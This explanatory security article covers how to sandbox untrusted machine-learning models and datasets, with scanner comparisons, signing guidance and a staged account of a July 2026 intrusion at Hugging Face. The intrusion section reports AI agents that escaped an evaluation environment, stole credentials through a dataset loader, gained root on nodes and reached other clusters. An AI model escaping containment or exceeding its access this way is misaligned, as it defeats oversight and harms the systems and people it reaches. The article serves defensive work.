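# Loading untrusted datasets and models in isolated containers without credentials or outbound network access

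## What happens when a pipeline opens someone else's file

Machine-learning teams usually download a model that someone else has trained and a dataset that someone else has collected, then adapt them to their own purpose. Many of these files come from public hubs, websites where anyone with an account can publish. The best known, Hugging Face, held about 2.1 million models in January 2026. By late November, security researchers at malspark were scanning 3.27 million public model repositories there, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

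Some models and datasets contain only data, but several common formats can also hold instructions that software carries out when it opens the file. Tens of thousands of repositories also ship ordinary program code next to the data. The *Security Policy* of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, says that "running untrusted models is equivalent to running untrusted code". The policy of TensorFlow, another such library, uses almost the same words. Both policies recommend opening untrusted models in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what the file can reach.

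### One job, step by step

Suppose a team wants a model to sort its customers' emails. An engineer rents a cloud machine with a graphics processor (GPU), logs in and starts a Python program. The program downloads a public dataset of labelled messages and a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers set by training). It loads both, then fine-tunes the model, training it further on new examples. Every third-party file or repository this pipeline takes in is an *artifact*: the weights, the configuration, the dataset, any code that came with them, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model works on.

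Only trusted code runs during the download, because the hub's client library copies bytes to disk without interpreting them. But the process already holds *credentials*, meaning any secret or identity that lets it act elsewhere. These probably include the engineer's hub token, and often a cloud role that the machine has by default. Loading usually follows immediately, which leaves no time to inspect the files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single standard call in transformers, Hugging Face's main model library, both downloads a repository's files and loads them.

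Next, the *loader*, the library function that turns an artifact on disk into objects in memory, reads the configuration to find out what kind of network to build. The library has its own code for standard designs. A new design, such as a model with an unusual way of encoding word order, needs additional Python code to apply the weights, so the publisher puts that code in the repository. This is *remote code*, and the loader imports and runs it if the user has set a flag allowing it to. Siddiq and colleagues counted 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with such code, or 1.74% of the total. The share is small, but it is concentrated in popular kinds of model. Of these models, 64.4% generate text, and the study's example is DeepSeek-R1, one of the most prominent open models of 2025.

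Remote code runs with the engineer's permissions, because an operating system grants permissions to processes and user accounts regardless of who wrote the code. Once the loader imports a stranger's file, the code in it can read whatever the engineer's program can read, including keys in the home directory, secrets in environment variables and other projects on the same disk. It can also open network connections and request anything from the cloud provider that the machine's role permits.

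The loader then reads the weights through *deserialization*, which rebuilds program objects from stored bytes. In some formats, those bytes can call arbitrary functions. Pickle, Python's built-in format, is the notorious example because its files are instructions to an interpreter. The safetensors format avoids this problem by holding only arrays of numbers and a table of contents for them. But Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, point out that weights-only files shift the trust to whoever supplies the code for the architecture.

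Datasets raise the same issue. Some repositories include a loading script, and Digregorio and colleagues cite a three-month monitoring effort on Hugging Face that found several poisoned scripts and 91 malicious models. A dataset without a script can also do harm. Some data formats let a file refer to other files by path, and a loader that follows the reference will read from the local disk and return the contents as if they were data. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's account of how an intruder used such a read to get a worker's secrets and tokens in July 2026.

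A stranger's code can still run after the model has loaded, including during fine-tuning. If the architecture came as remote code, that code handles every batch of training examples. TensorFlow models are graphs of operations, some of which can access files or the network. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) describes models that run code, leak data or alter system files, either on loading or later, when the user asks for a prediction. A team that loads a model in a sandbox, sees nothing happen and moves it to an ordinary workstation for training has therefore guarded against only part of the risk. The move probably also exposes more to theft, because the training machine holds the customers' emails and the keys to the storage where the results go.

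### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker can do and what the defender can assume. In this one, the attacker controls every byte of the artifact, including the weights, code, configuration, dataset rows and documentation. It is sensible to assume the attacker also controls any extra packages the repository asks the user to install.

The attacker may also control the name an artifact is published under. Siddiq and colleagues describe three routes: copying a harmless model, adding a payload and republishing it as an improved version; hijacking a respected maintainer's account and changing the original; or tampering with the files in transit or in a cache, while the repository itself stays clean. After a hijack, download counts and verified badges help the attacker, because people are more willing to allow remote code from a source they know. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't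 Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, add that attackers can run their files through the public scanners before publishing and keep changing them until no scanner flags them.

The host machine and the installed libraries start out uncompromised. Digregorio and colleagues assume an attacker with no earlier access to the victim's system and no control over its settings or loader flags. Ali and Case also rule out prior control of the operating system's kernel. These assumptions matter because a sandbox cannot protect a machine that an attacker already controls, but they apply only until the file opens. The operator (the person or team running the pipeline) is honest but may be hurried or mistaken. Siddiq and colleagues found persistent confusion among developers about what allowing remote code means.

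Ali and Case built a tool that loads and runs each model while recording its requests to the operating system. They ran it on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It caught 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600. One of them opened a remote command line for its author and went undetected for three days, by which time it had been downloaded 108 times. The tool would have missed any payload that stayed dormant during the test. Digregorio and colleagues quote a much looser count from the scanning company Protect AI, which had found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, though suspicious features are often innocent. At the rate Ali and Case found, a service that opens every upload is certain to open malicious models, while an engineer who opens a dozen well-known models a year will probably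 never encounter one.

### Three conditions of harm, and a control for each

An attacker usually needs three things to do serious damage: the ability to run code or just read local files, something worth stealing within reach, and a way to get it out.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) relays findings by JFrog, a software security company, about a November 2026 campaign. An AI agent had published a fake language model whose configuration directed the loader to the attacker's Python files. When the model was loaded, those files collected the process's environment variables and any token for the surrounding computer cluster, then saved the data as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. The agent had first tried the model on its own machine, which published its own API key and database password. Hugging Face disabled the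 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no other victim.

Each condition has its own control. Loader settings can prevent the foothold, since with remote code switched off, the loader would never have imported those Python files. Removing credentials limits what an attacker can steal. Without them, the November payload would have collected little more than a description of the hardware. Blocking *egress*, meaning all outbound network traffic from the sandbox, keeps stolen data from leaving. The block has to include trusted sites, because the campaign sent its stolen data to Hugging Face, the one site that a pipeline of this kind almost certainly permits. A firewall that blocks only unfamiliar addresses would have let the data through.

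The second and third controls are usually applied in a *container*, a group of processes with a restricted view of the system that still shares the host's kernel. In its documentation for TorchServe, a tool for running models as a service, PyTorch warns that loading an untrusted model file inside a container "does not guarantee isolation from a security perspective". Part of the reason is the shared kernel. A more ordinary reason is that people often start containers with secrets in the environment variables and the network open. Among other places, the November payload searched the environment variables of the container's first process.

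In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes much the same structure in AI agents that use tools. The danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Instructions in the untrusted content can redirect the language model, so the attack doesn't need a flaw in a loader. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft in both cases.

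Some of these controls are more dependable than others. Loader settings work only if someone has anticipated every path by which a file can run code or read the disk. Removing credentials does not require that foresight, because an attacker cannot steal a token that is not there. But some valuable data has to stay in the container. The team in the example cannot fine-tune on its customers' emails without giving the container access to them, so blocking outbound network access provides nearly all of the protection for those emails.

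### Why the design expects the first control to fail

Loaders documented as secure are not enough protection on their own. Digregorio and colleagues tested two of them, Keras with its "safe mode" and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a crafted file run arbitrary code. In one case, a user who turned on safe mode and opened a file in an older Keras format got no protection and no warning. Google's security staff replied to the report that they "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", although the Keras team still fixed the fault.

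Scanning files before loading them helps, but scanners vary widely in what they catch. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case's tool caught, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan (part of Hugging Face's own checks) 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison probably favors Ali and Case's tool, since the sample includes only models it detected, but it still shows that a clean scan is weak evidence that a file is safe. Strict allowlists permit only named functions. Ali and Case report that one such system, PickleBall, blocked the malicious payloads in its evaluation but also failed to load 20% of benign models, which gives users a recurring reason to turn it off.

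The maintainers of Apache Spark, a data-processing engine, write in their guidance that libraries can supply safeguards but "cannot guarantee security when loading arbitrary third-party models", so users should isolate the models and restrict their access to files, network and credentials. Good loader settings are still worth having because they reduce how often the other controls have to stop an attack. According to ThreatRoundup, the November campaign also hid its payload in two pickle files, and the default settings of recent PyTorch versions would have stopped both.

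### Harm that needs no way out, and harm that isolation does not touch

Malicious code in a sealed sandbox can do damage even if it can't steal anything. It can delete or encrypt any data it has permission to write, and ransomware is among the behaviours that Ali and Case designed their tool to recognise. It can also occupy the processors. PyTorch's developers, referring to their own test machines, call GPU hardware "a lucrative target for resource misuse". Finally, it can alter the results, which may be the worst of these harms because the fine-tuned checkpoint is the one thing the team intends to take out of the sandbox and use.

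Blocking network access prevents none of this, so the sandbox needs further limits. Inputs should be read-only copies, so that untrusted code can't damage the originals. Ali and Case run each model in a separate process with caps on processor time, memory, open files and the number of child processes, and the same caps suit a sandbox for everyday work. Any output needs checking before anyone relies on it, since untrusted code may have written it.

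Even a perfect sandbox protects only the machine and its secrets. It does not show that the model or the data is sound. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that hidden behaviour in a model's weights looks like any other capability until its trigger appears. Poisoned training data is no easier to spot by watching a process load it. Two of the models that malspark found in November 2026 began every reply with a command that would install remote-control software on a Windows machine. The command is harmless text in a sandbox but becomes dangerous when a person or a coding assistant copies it elsewhere and runs it. PyTorch's developers advise against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model, even a sandboxed one, so the team with the customer emails would have to decide whether it trusts the model's publisher enough to give the model those emails.

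## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face's production systems by uploading datasets that the company's own software opened. It is the best-documented case of a dataset compromising the pipeline that processed it, because both companies involved, Hugging Face and OpenAI, have published accounts. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August.

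The intruders were AI agents running on OpenAI models, mainly an unreleased research model. They had escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation of hacking skills. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions and set out to steal them.

### What the dataset workers had within reach

Hugging Face runs a dataset server that returns the first rows of user-uploaded datasets on request. Programs called workers open the datasets. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, ran each worker in a *pod*, a set of containers that start and stop together. In Kubernetes, each machine is a *node*, and a group of nodes under common control is a *cluster*.

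The workers met all three conditions for serious harm. They took configurations from any user and ran in production with access to secrets, internal networks and cloud credentials, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). They could also connect to public websites.

The loader had one relevant defence, an allowlist of the web addresses from which a dataset could draw its data. The security-software company Elastic notes that the allowlist worked at first, blocking the agents when they tried to make a worker fetch credentials from the *instance metadata service*, a local address where a cloud machine can get its own temporary cloud credentials. The agents then turned to files on the worker itself. As noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains, the allowlist covered remote destinations but not local paths.

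On 10 July, one of the agents found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the others. All 14 had permission to write to the hub, so the agents could also publish under other users' names.

### From one file to several clusters

At 04:35 UTC on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset file in HDF5, a format for numerical arrays that lets a file keep its raw data in another file. This one pointed to the file through which Linux exposes the worker's environment variables. Three minutes later, the agent triggered the request for the dataset's first rows, and the worker returned its environment variables as data, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. By 05:04, the credentials were on a message board that the agents shared.

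Before any code had run on the worker, an agent confirmed that a pair of stolen cloud storage keys worked and identified the storage they opened. The same flaw also let the agents read the worker's source code, which presumably helped them find the next flaw.

That flaw was that the loader evaluated template expressions (small formulas embedded in text) in descriptions of where the pieces of a dataset are stored. An agent first established that such an expression could run an operating-system command, without running one. At 16:07, about eleven and a half hours after the first theft, an agent used the flaw to run a command on a worker.

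Later that day, an agent used the template flaw to install a small control script. Every five seconds, the script fetched instructions from a public Hugging Face dataset, ran any new ones and uploaded the results to the same dataset. When it started on a new worker, it also sent back details of the worker's network, some database results and temporary credentials from the instance metadata service. Code running inside the pod could reach the address that the allowlist had protected. By OpenAI's count, its agents ran code on 41 production workers.

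One agent could use the node's cloud credentials to look up its own node and pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another got further by requesting new service-account tokens, which identify a program to the cluster, and entering a privileged pod. From there it gained root access, which gives unlimited administrator rights, on the node. OpenAI confirms root access on at least one production node. According to noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, the agents spread across eleven nodes.

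The agents collected more credentials through the evening. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they opened an internal database at 19:59 with a fixed password from the worker's environment, and at 20:23 read a single Kubernetes secret holding 136 production keys. The credentials they collected that weekend included keys to the company's virtual private network (VPN), source code and internal messaging platform. They also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, which let them make valid tokens instead of stealing them.

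The agents reached other clusters through a connector, a service Hugging Face used to manage access to them. The connector's credential was shared between clusters, and a provisioning error had put its account in the Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. A worker's own service-account token was enough to read the credential. Noze dates the credential's use to 22:43. Around midnight, an agent was listing about 54 Kubernetes destinations. Early on 12 July, agents created a pod with full access to its host machine in one connected cluster, then another pod in a second cluster.

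According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one worker pod to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. That figure counts from the first command OpenAI could confirm. Intelliway dates the first probing of the cluster to almost six hours earlier, at 10:10 on 11 July. If the agents were already running code by then, the progression could have taken up to 19 hours, but they may instead have probed the cluster with a token they obtained by reading files.

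On the evening of 12 July, the agents used the stolen VPN key to connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's internal network, and within two hours they downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security tools had been raising alerts, but nobody linked them in time. When the security team responded, it traced the entry point to the software that processed dataset configurations, shut that software down and cut internal network access. The last recorded action was at 14:14 on 13 July.

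### The scale of the attack and its damage

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, but many of these did not touch its systems. Noze's daily breakdown lists 4,914 actions on the first two days, when the agents were building their base elsewhere and doing reconnaissance. This leaves at most about 12,700 for the three days of the break-in, including 7,677 on 11 July. The earlier activity also explains why the log covers four and a half days while Hugging Face writes of "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", in a passage reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

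The number of actions is a poor measure of harm. Most led nowhere, as ZenML points out, and the agents often repeated steps that had already succeeded. The number matters mainly to defenders, because an attacker that can try thousands of routes with little effort will probably find an obscure misconfiguration that a human intruder would have missed.

The intrusion affected customers much less than the agents' access might suggest. According to the timeline summary that Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym, the benchmark in OpenAI's evaluation, or to the related CyberGym. The only customer records they read were operational metadata about searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), and its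 published packages and container images matched their expected fingerprints. The agents read the dataset server's internal database but did not write to it, and network records ruled out bulk copying.

These findings mostly concern customers and the public. Hugging Face's own losses included the four code repositories and many production credentials. OpenAI also reports that an agent changed a private source repository, opened a draft proposal to merge the change and triggered an automated build that contacted an outside address. The proposal was closed without being merged. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. This is consistent with OpenAI's account if the review covered only what remained after the agent's branch was deleted.

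Harm to customers was limited, probably more because the agents were looking for the answers to a test than because of any barrier inside the network. An intruder with the same access who wanted to sell private models or plant malware in popular ones could have done far more damage.

### Why the first disclosure describes a different flaw

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face blamed two "code-execution paths": "a remote-code dataset loader" and a template injection in a dataset configuration. The description of the loader suggests that a worker ran a Python script shipped with a dataset. By 27 July, the company was instead describing a file read through HDF5, followed by the template injection. OpenAI agrees with the later version and says the agent ran no operating-system commands when it read the files.

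The "remote-code dataset loader" and the HDF5 file read are probably the same entry point. Both of Hugging Face's accounts of the intrusion list two ways in, one of which is the template injection, and the timeline places both flaws in the same "config-driven data loader". Hugging Face published the disclosure three days after the last recorded action, while it was still assessing the damage. This timing suggests, though it doesn't prove, that Hugging Face had most likely identified the vulnerable component but not yet worked out exactly what the malicious file did. The later description, the HDF5 file read, has better support because OpenAI's event log records when the file was created, uploaded and opened, to the minute.

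Disabling remote code in the loader settings would not have prevented this theft, because the ordinary, trusted code for opening HDF5 files read the worker's secrets.

### The repairs

Hugging Face closed both paths into the worker. ZenML reports that the company fixed the template flaw by no longer evaluating template expressions in dataset configurations. Hugging Face also blocked pods from reaching the instance metadata service. According to noze, this restriction was not in place before the attack.

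The company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then also replaced those for clusters that the agents had not directly accessed. Where it could, it switched to workload identity, which gives each program credentials tied to its own job instead of a stored key. The connector now has separate credentials for each cluster. It previously returned the full list of clusters to any client, which accounts for the 54 destinations.

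Hugging Face first rebuilt the compromised nodes and later rebuilt whole clusters from scratch. (The news site Forkast mentions one rebuilt cluster, while ZenML mentions several.) Hugging Face also introduced stricter admission controls, the rules that determine which pods can start in a cluster.

Of these repairs, the metadata block and narrower credentials will probably matter most in the long run, because they don't depend on anyone foreseeing the next loader flaw.

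Replacing the credentials was essential because the agents had left copies in public places. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how researchers decoded more than 80,000 of the agents' payloads from chains of public short links. The payloads included Hugging Face access keys and had been publicly available for over two months. Hugging Face told the researchers that it had revoked the keys in July and that the payloads matched its own findings, though it had not known about these links. The discovery gives some outside support to an account that otherwise comes mainly from the two companies involved.

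### What would have stopped each stage

The table lists the stages in roughly the order they happened. Some of the controls are fixes that Hugging Face has since made. The others are inferences from how the attack worked, and nobody has tested them by replaying the attack.

| Stage | What the worker offered | Control that would have removed it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading local files | A loader that followed a dataset's references to the worker's own disk | Refusing references to anything outside the dataset | Hugging Face closed the path; the exact check is inference |
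| Stealing secrets from the environment | Production tokens, cloud storage keys and a database password | Starting the worker without credentials | Inference |
| Running code | Evaluation of template expressions in dataset configurations | Removing template evaluation | Repair, reported by ZenML |
| Taking the node's cloud credentials | Access to the instance metadata service | Blocking that service for pods | Repair, reported by ZenML and Forkast |
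| Controlling workers from outside | Connections to the hub and other public sites | Blocking all egress from the worker | Inference |
| Becoming root on nodes | Credentials that could obtain further tokens and reach privileged pods | Giving the worker no cluster or node credentials, and refusing new privileged pods | Inference; Hugging Face reports stricter admission controls in general terms |
| Entering other clusters | A token that could read the shared connector credential | Separate credentials for each cluster, out of the worker's reach | Separate credentials are a repair; keeping them out of reach is inference |
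| Reaching the VPN and source code | A route to cluster secrets that held the keys | Storing those keys where no dataset worker can read them | Inference |

Removing credentials would have helped at more stages than any other control, but only if it had covered the worker's environment, the metadata service and the pod's service-account token. With an empty environment, the HDF5 file would have exposed little beyond source code and settings. But the template flaw would still have let the agents run code that could obtain credentials from the metadata service or use the service-account token.

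Stronger isolation between the container and its host would probably have made less difference. According to Noze, the agents moved through Hugging Face by presenting valid credentials, which Kubernetes accepted, rather than by exploiting software. They could have misused the same tokens from a virtual machine in much the same way.

Blocking outbound network access would have disabled the control script, which depended on reaching a public dataset. It would not have stopped the first theft, because the dataset server returned the stolen secrets in its normal reply. Some of the output from the agents' later commands also came back through Hugging Face's interface. A service that shows datasets to the public has to send a response to anyone who requests one, including an attacker.

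A team that opens a dataset for its own use is less exposed. If a malicious file makes the loader read a local secret, the secret ends up in the team's copy of the data, where the attacker can't see it. The secret could still leak, for example if code running in the sandbox sends it out or the team publishes a cleaned version of the dataset.

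## Moving files into and out of the sandbox

Hugging Face's dataset workers downloaded files, parsed them and returned the results from a single environment that had secrets and a network connection. A safer design separates these three steps, so that the process parsing untrusted files has no credentials or internet access.

| Stage | Network | Credentials | Work on the artifact | Where it can write |
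|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | The hub only | At most a read-only hub token | Copies bytes, never parses them | The intake store |
| Open | None | None | Parses, converts or trains | One empty output folder |
| Release | None | None during the checks; a separate signer holds the signing key | Checks the output and parses it again | The store of approved files |

The fetch stage has outbound network access, so it must not interpret anything it downloads. Unpacking an archive, generating a preview and reading a configuration file to decide what to download next all count as parsing and belong in the open stage. The transformers call that both downloads and loads a model doesn't fit this design, but the hub's client library has functions that only copy files to disk. Most public files need no token. For private repositories, a read-only token limits the damage if someone steals it, unlike the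 write tokens the agents found in July 2026.

### Fetching a fixed set of files

By default, Hugging Face's download functions fetch the latest version from a repository's main branch, so the same script can download different files on different days. *Download files from the Hub* describes a setting that selects a particular branch, tag or commit hash (the identifier of one exact version). Publishers can move branches and tags to new content, so only a commit hash ensures that the script always downloads the same files. The setting requires the full-length hash, not the seven-character short form that developers often copy.

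Pinning a commit protects a pipeline from later changes, such as those made by someone who hijacks the publisher's account, but it doesn't help if the pinned version was already malicious.

The fetch stage should also record each file's size and digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. Sharif notes in an Internet-Draft (a working proposal for a standard) that TLS, the encryption used for web downloads, protects a model only until the connection ends. To detect later changes, the open stage can recompute the digest before parsing and stop if a cache or shared disk has supplied a different file.

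The next step is to choose which files to download. A repository often holds the same weights in several formats, along with scripts, notebooks and package lists. The download functions accept file name patterns to include or exclude, and Hugging Face gives the example of skipping `.bin` files if the job will use only safetensors. A list of files to include is safer, because an exclusion list lets through any file type that nobody thought to exclude.

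A file's extension is only a rough guide to its contents. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded one malicious pickle file under several extensions. Hugging Face's pickle scanner flagged it when the name ended in `.pkl` or `.pt`, but labelled it "not a pickle" when the name ended in `.skops` or `.keras`. The team should therefore decide in advance which loader to use for each file, and reject the file if that loader fails instead of trying a more permissive one.

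Package lists are especially risky because installing the packages brings in more untrusted code. The team should build the sandbox's software beforehand from packages it has approved. Chainguard's *The maturity gap in ML pipeline infrastructure* (2026) recommends pinning and hashing these packages, and waiting before letting new releases into the pipeline. Chainguard sells rebuilt packages, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but teams can follow this advice without buying them.

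The fetch stage stores the files where later stages can only read them, so a malicious job can't alter the copy that the next job opens.

### Popularity and reputation

Many people judge a repository by its downloads, likes and publisher's name, and in May 2026 an attacker exploited all three. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes the attacker's repository. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release and copied its description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

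The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer calls these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two predictable patterns. The download count is therefore not a reliable measure of how many people ran the script. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories under another account, several of them named after well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

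Pinning would not have kept this script's behavior constant, because the script downloaded its instructions from a public website each time it ran. The attacker could therefore change the attack without touching the repository. An allowlist of file types would have worked much better, because the harmful files were a Python script and a Windows batch file, and a pipeline that loads only weights needs neither.

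A genuine publisher's name is better evidence than a download count, but it is only as reliable as the security of the publisher's account. Reputable publishers also release files in risky formats. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%). Their publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month. If a team loads files from famous publishers outside the sandbox, an attacker who steals one of those publishers' accounts can get into the team's systems.

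### What scanners catch

Hugging Face scans every file each time someone changes a repository. One of its tools, the general antivirus program ClamAV, searches for signatures of known malware, but Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* states that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits. For those, the hub lists the functions and modules that a pickle file would import, without running the file, and highlights any that look suspicious. The same page warns that this is "not 100% foolproof". Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that a file with no result may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

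Other static scanners, which also read a file without running it, differ mainly in the lists they use. ModelScan has a denylist of dangerous functions, Fickling has an allowlist of safe ones, and PickleScan combines the two. A denylist fails if the attacker finds a dangerous function that isn't on it, as *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrates. The paper also shows that a file can sometimes reach a forbidden function through a permitted module. A strict allowlist flags many harmless files, because some functions that can help an attacker are also used to rebuild legitimate models.

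Qin and colleagues designed their scanner, DITTO, to examine how a file uses each function. DITTO uses the ordinary loader to find the pickle data, so it examines the same bytes as a real load. It then imitates the pickle interpreter, but records sensitive steps, such as imports and function calls, instead of carrying them out. It discards the routine steps, which cuts the record by almost 90%, and passes the rest to a language model that classifies the behaviour as likely benign or likely malicious.

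The team tested DITTO and three existing scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious models.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

The error rates cover only the files that each scanner could read, which makes ModelScan look better because it failed to read about a fifth of the files. The benchmark also probably favours DITTO. Hugging Face's scanner had either returned no valid result for about three quarters of the benign files or wrongly labelled them unsafe, and the malicious set includes two examples of an attack that Qin and colleagues discovered.

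DITTO's results also depend on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though Qin and colleagues describe these as obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted the one such attempt that Qin and colleagues describe, but they accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed.

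False alarms matter because malicious files are rare. Ali and Case found that one file in 2,600 on Hugging Face was malicious. At that rate, 10,000 files would contain about four malicious ones. At the rates in the table, DITTO would flag about 70 harmless files, and PickleScan would flag nearly 2,900. People who review thousands of false alarms will probably start approving files without looking closely.

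A determined attacker can evade scanners more often than these averages suggest. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) created 3,000 malicious files that relied on an extra module or package to do harm. PickleScan and ModelScan flagged none of them. Fickling flagged all 3,000, but also 2,834 of 3,000 benign files. One version of the attack passed all five scanners on Hugging Face. It also usually got past PyTorch's restricted loader, because it replaced a module that the loader trusted. These attacks work only if the victim also installs or downloads the extra code, which is a strong reason for the fetch stage to refuse that code.

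PickleScan caught every malicious file in Qin and colleagues' study but raised false alarms on more than a quarter of the benign ones. In Pradhan and colleagues' study, it caught no malicious files and raised no false alarms. The results probably differ because the two teams counted its warnings about unfamiliar imports differently.

Scanners can also give false reassurance about formats they don't support. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two malicious Skops files to Hugging Face, which labelled both "Safe" because none of its scanners could analyse them. Hugging Face also labelled two harmless Keras files "Unsafe" because each contained a Lambda layer, which can hold Python code. In the researchers' survey of 53 practitioners, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with integrated scanners.

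A scan is therefore useful for rejecting files, but a clean result does not justify opening a file outside the sandbox. Scanners parse the file, so they also belong in the open stage. DITTO needs some adjustment to run there because it sends the record to a hosted language model by default, which requires a network connection and an API key. Running a language model inside the sandbox would avoid both.

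### Checking what comes out

Code that takes over the open stage can write anything to the output folder, including a convincing log of a successful conversion. The release stage should treat every file in the folder as if an attacker wrote it, even files the team's own script was supposed to produce.

Output from the sandbox is easier to handle if it is in a format that can hold only data. Chainguard recommends deserializing risky models in isolation and converting them to such a format before production use. The usual choice for weights is safetensors, which Hugging Face says the security firm Trail of Bits has audited.

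The release stage compares the converted file with a schema, a description of what the file should contain. The schema has to come from a trusted source, such as the library's code for the architecture, because an attacker who controls the downloaded configuration could write a schema there to match the malicious file. The comparison runs in a new process in a clean container, because the old one may still be running the attacker's code. The new container also needs isolation, since even a simple parser can have a flaw.

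Suppose the email-sorting team chooses a checkpoint that its publisher offers only as a pickle file. The model is a BERT-base classifier, a standard text model with about 110 million weights, and it sorts messages into five categories. The fetch stage downloads the checkpoint, configuration and tokenizer at a full commit hash, records their digests and refuses everything else. In the open stage, a script loads the checkpoint with a restricted loader, copies out the named arrays of numbers and writes them to a single safetensors file. It leaves behind any other content, such as saved training settings. The release stage then checks that:

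1. The output folder contains one ordinary file with the expected name. It contains no links, because a link could make the checking process read a different file.
2. The file is about 438 MB, which is the size of 109,486,085 weights at four bytes each plus a short table of contents.
3. The table of contents lists exactly the 201 arrays that the library's BERT code expects, with none missing and none added.
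4. Each array has the right shape. The table of word vectors, for example, has 30,522 rows and 768 columns, and the final layer has five rows of 768.
5. Every array holds 32-bit floating-point numbers, none of them infinite or undefined.
6. The arrays account for every byte after the table of contents, with no gaps or overlaps.
7. The optional field for notes contains nothing except the format label that the library requires.

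The first two checks come before any parsing, so they can reject a crude attack without exposing the parser to it. The team generates a new configuration from the library's defaults, fills in the five category names itself, and releases that instead of the downloaded one. The tokenizer's digest should match that of the standard BERT vocabulary the team already has. A file of random numbers could still pass all seven checks, so the team also measures the model's accuracy on some of its own labelled emails, again in isolation.

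### What a signature proves

Once a file passes, the release stage computes its digest and a separate signer signs it. *Sentry* (2025) explains that a signature lets a user verify that nobody tampered with an artifact in transit. The signature also ties the artifact to whoever holds the signing key.

The main standard for signing models is the Open Source Security Foundation's OpenSSF Model Signing specification. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it as a way for organisations to verify that models are authentic and untampered. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the signature covers a manifest that lists the path and hash of every file in the model's repository.

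The manifest should cover everything the team will use. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on templates, the text that software wraps around a user's message before it reaches a model. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it at the time of use stops this attack, but signing only the weights does not. Many teams also quantize models, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. Doing this after signing produces new bytes that the original signature does not cover, a gap that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines. The simplest remedy is to quantize before the release checks and sign the version that will run.

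Most downloads have no publisher's signature to check. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, but Chainguard found in early 2026 that signed models were available on only a few platforms. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that serving systems don't automatically check signatures when they download a model. If an artifact is unsigned, the team can use the digest from the fetch stage to check that the file hasn't changed since they first downloaded it, but not to verify who made it.

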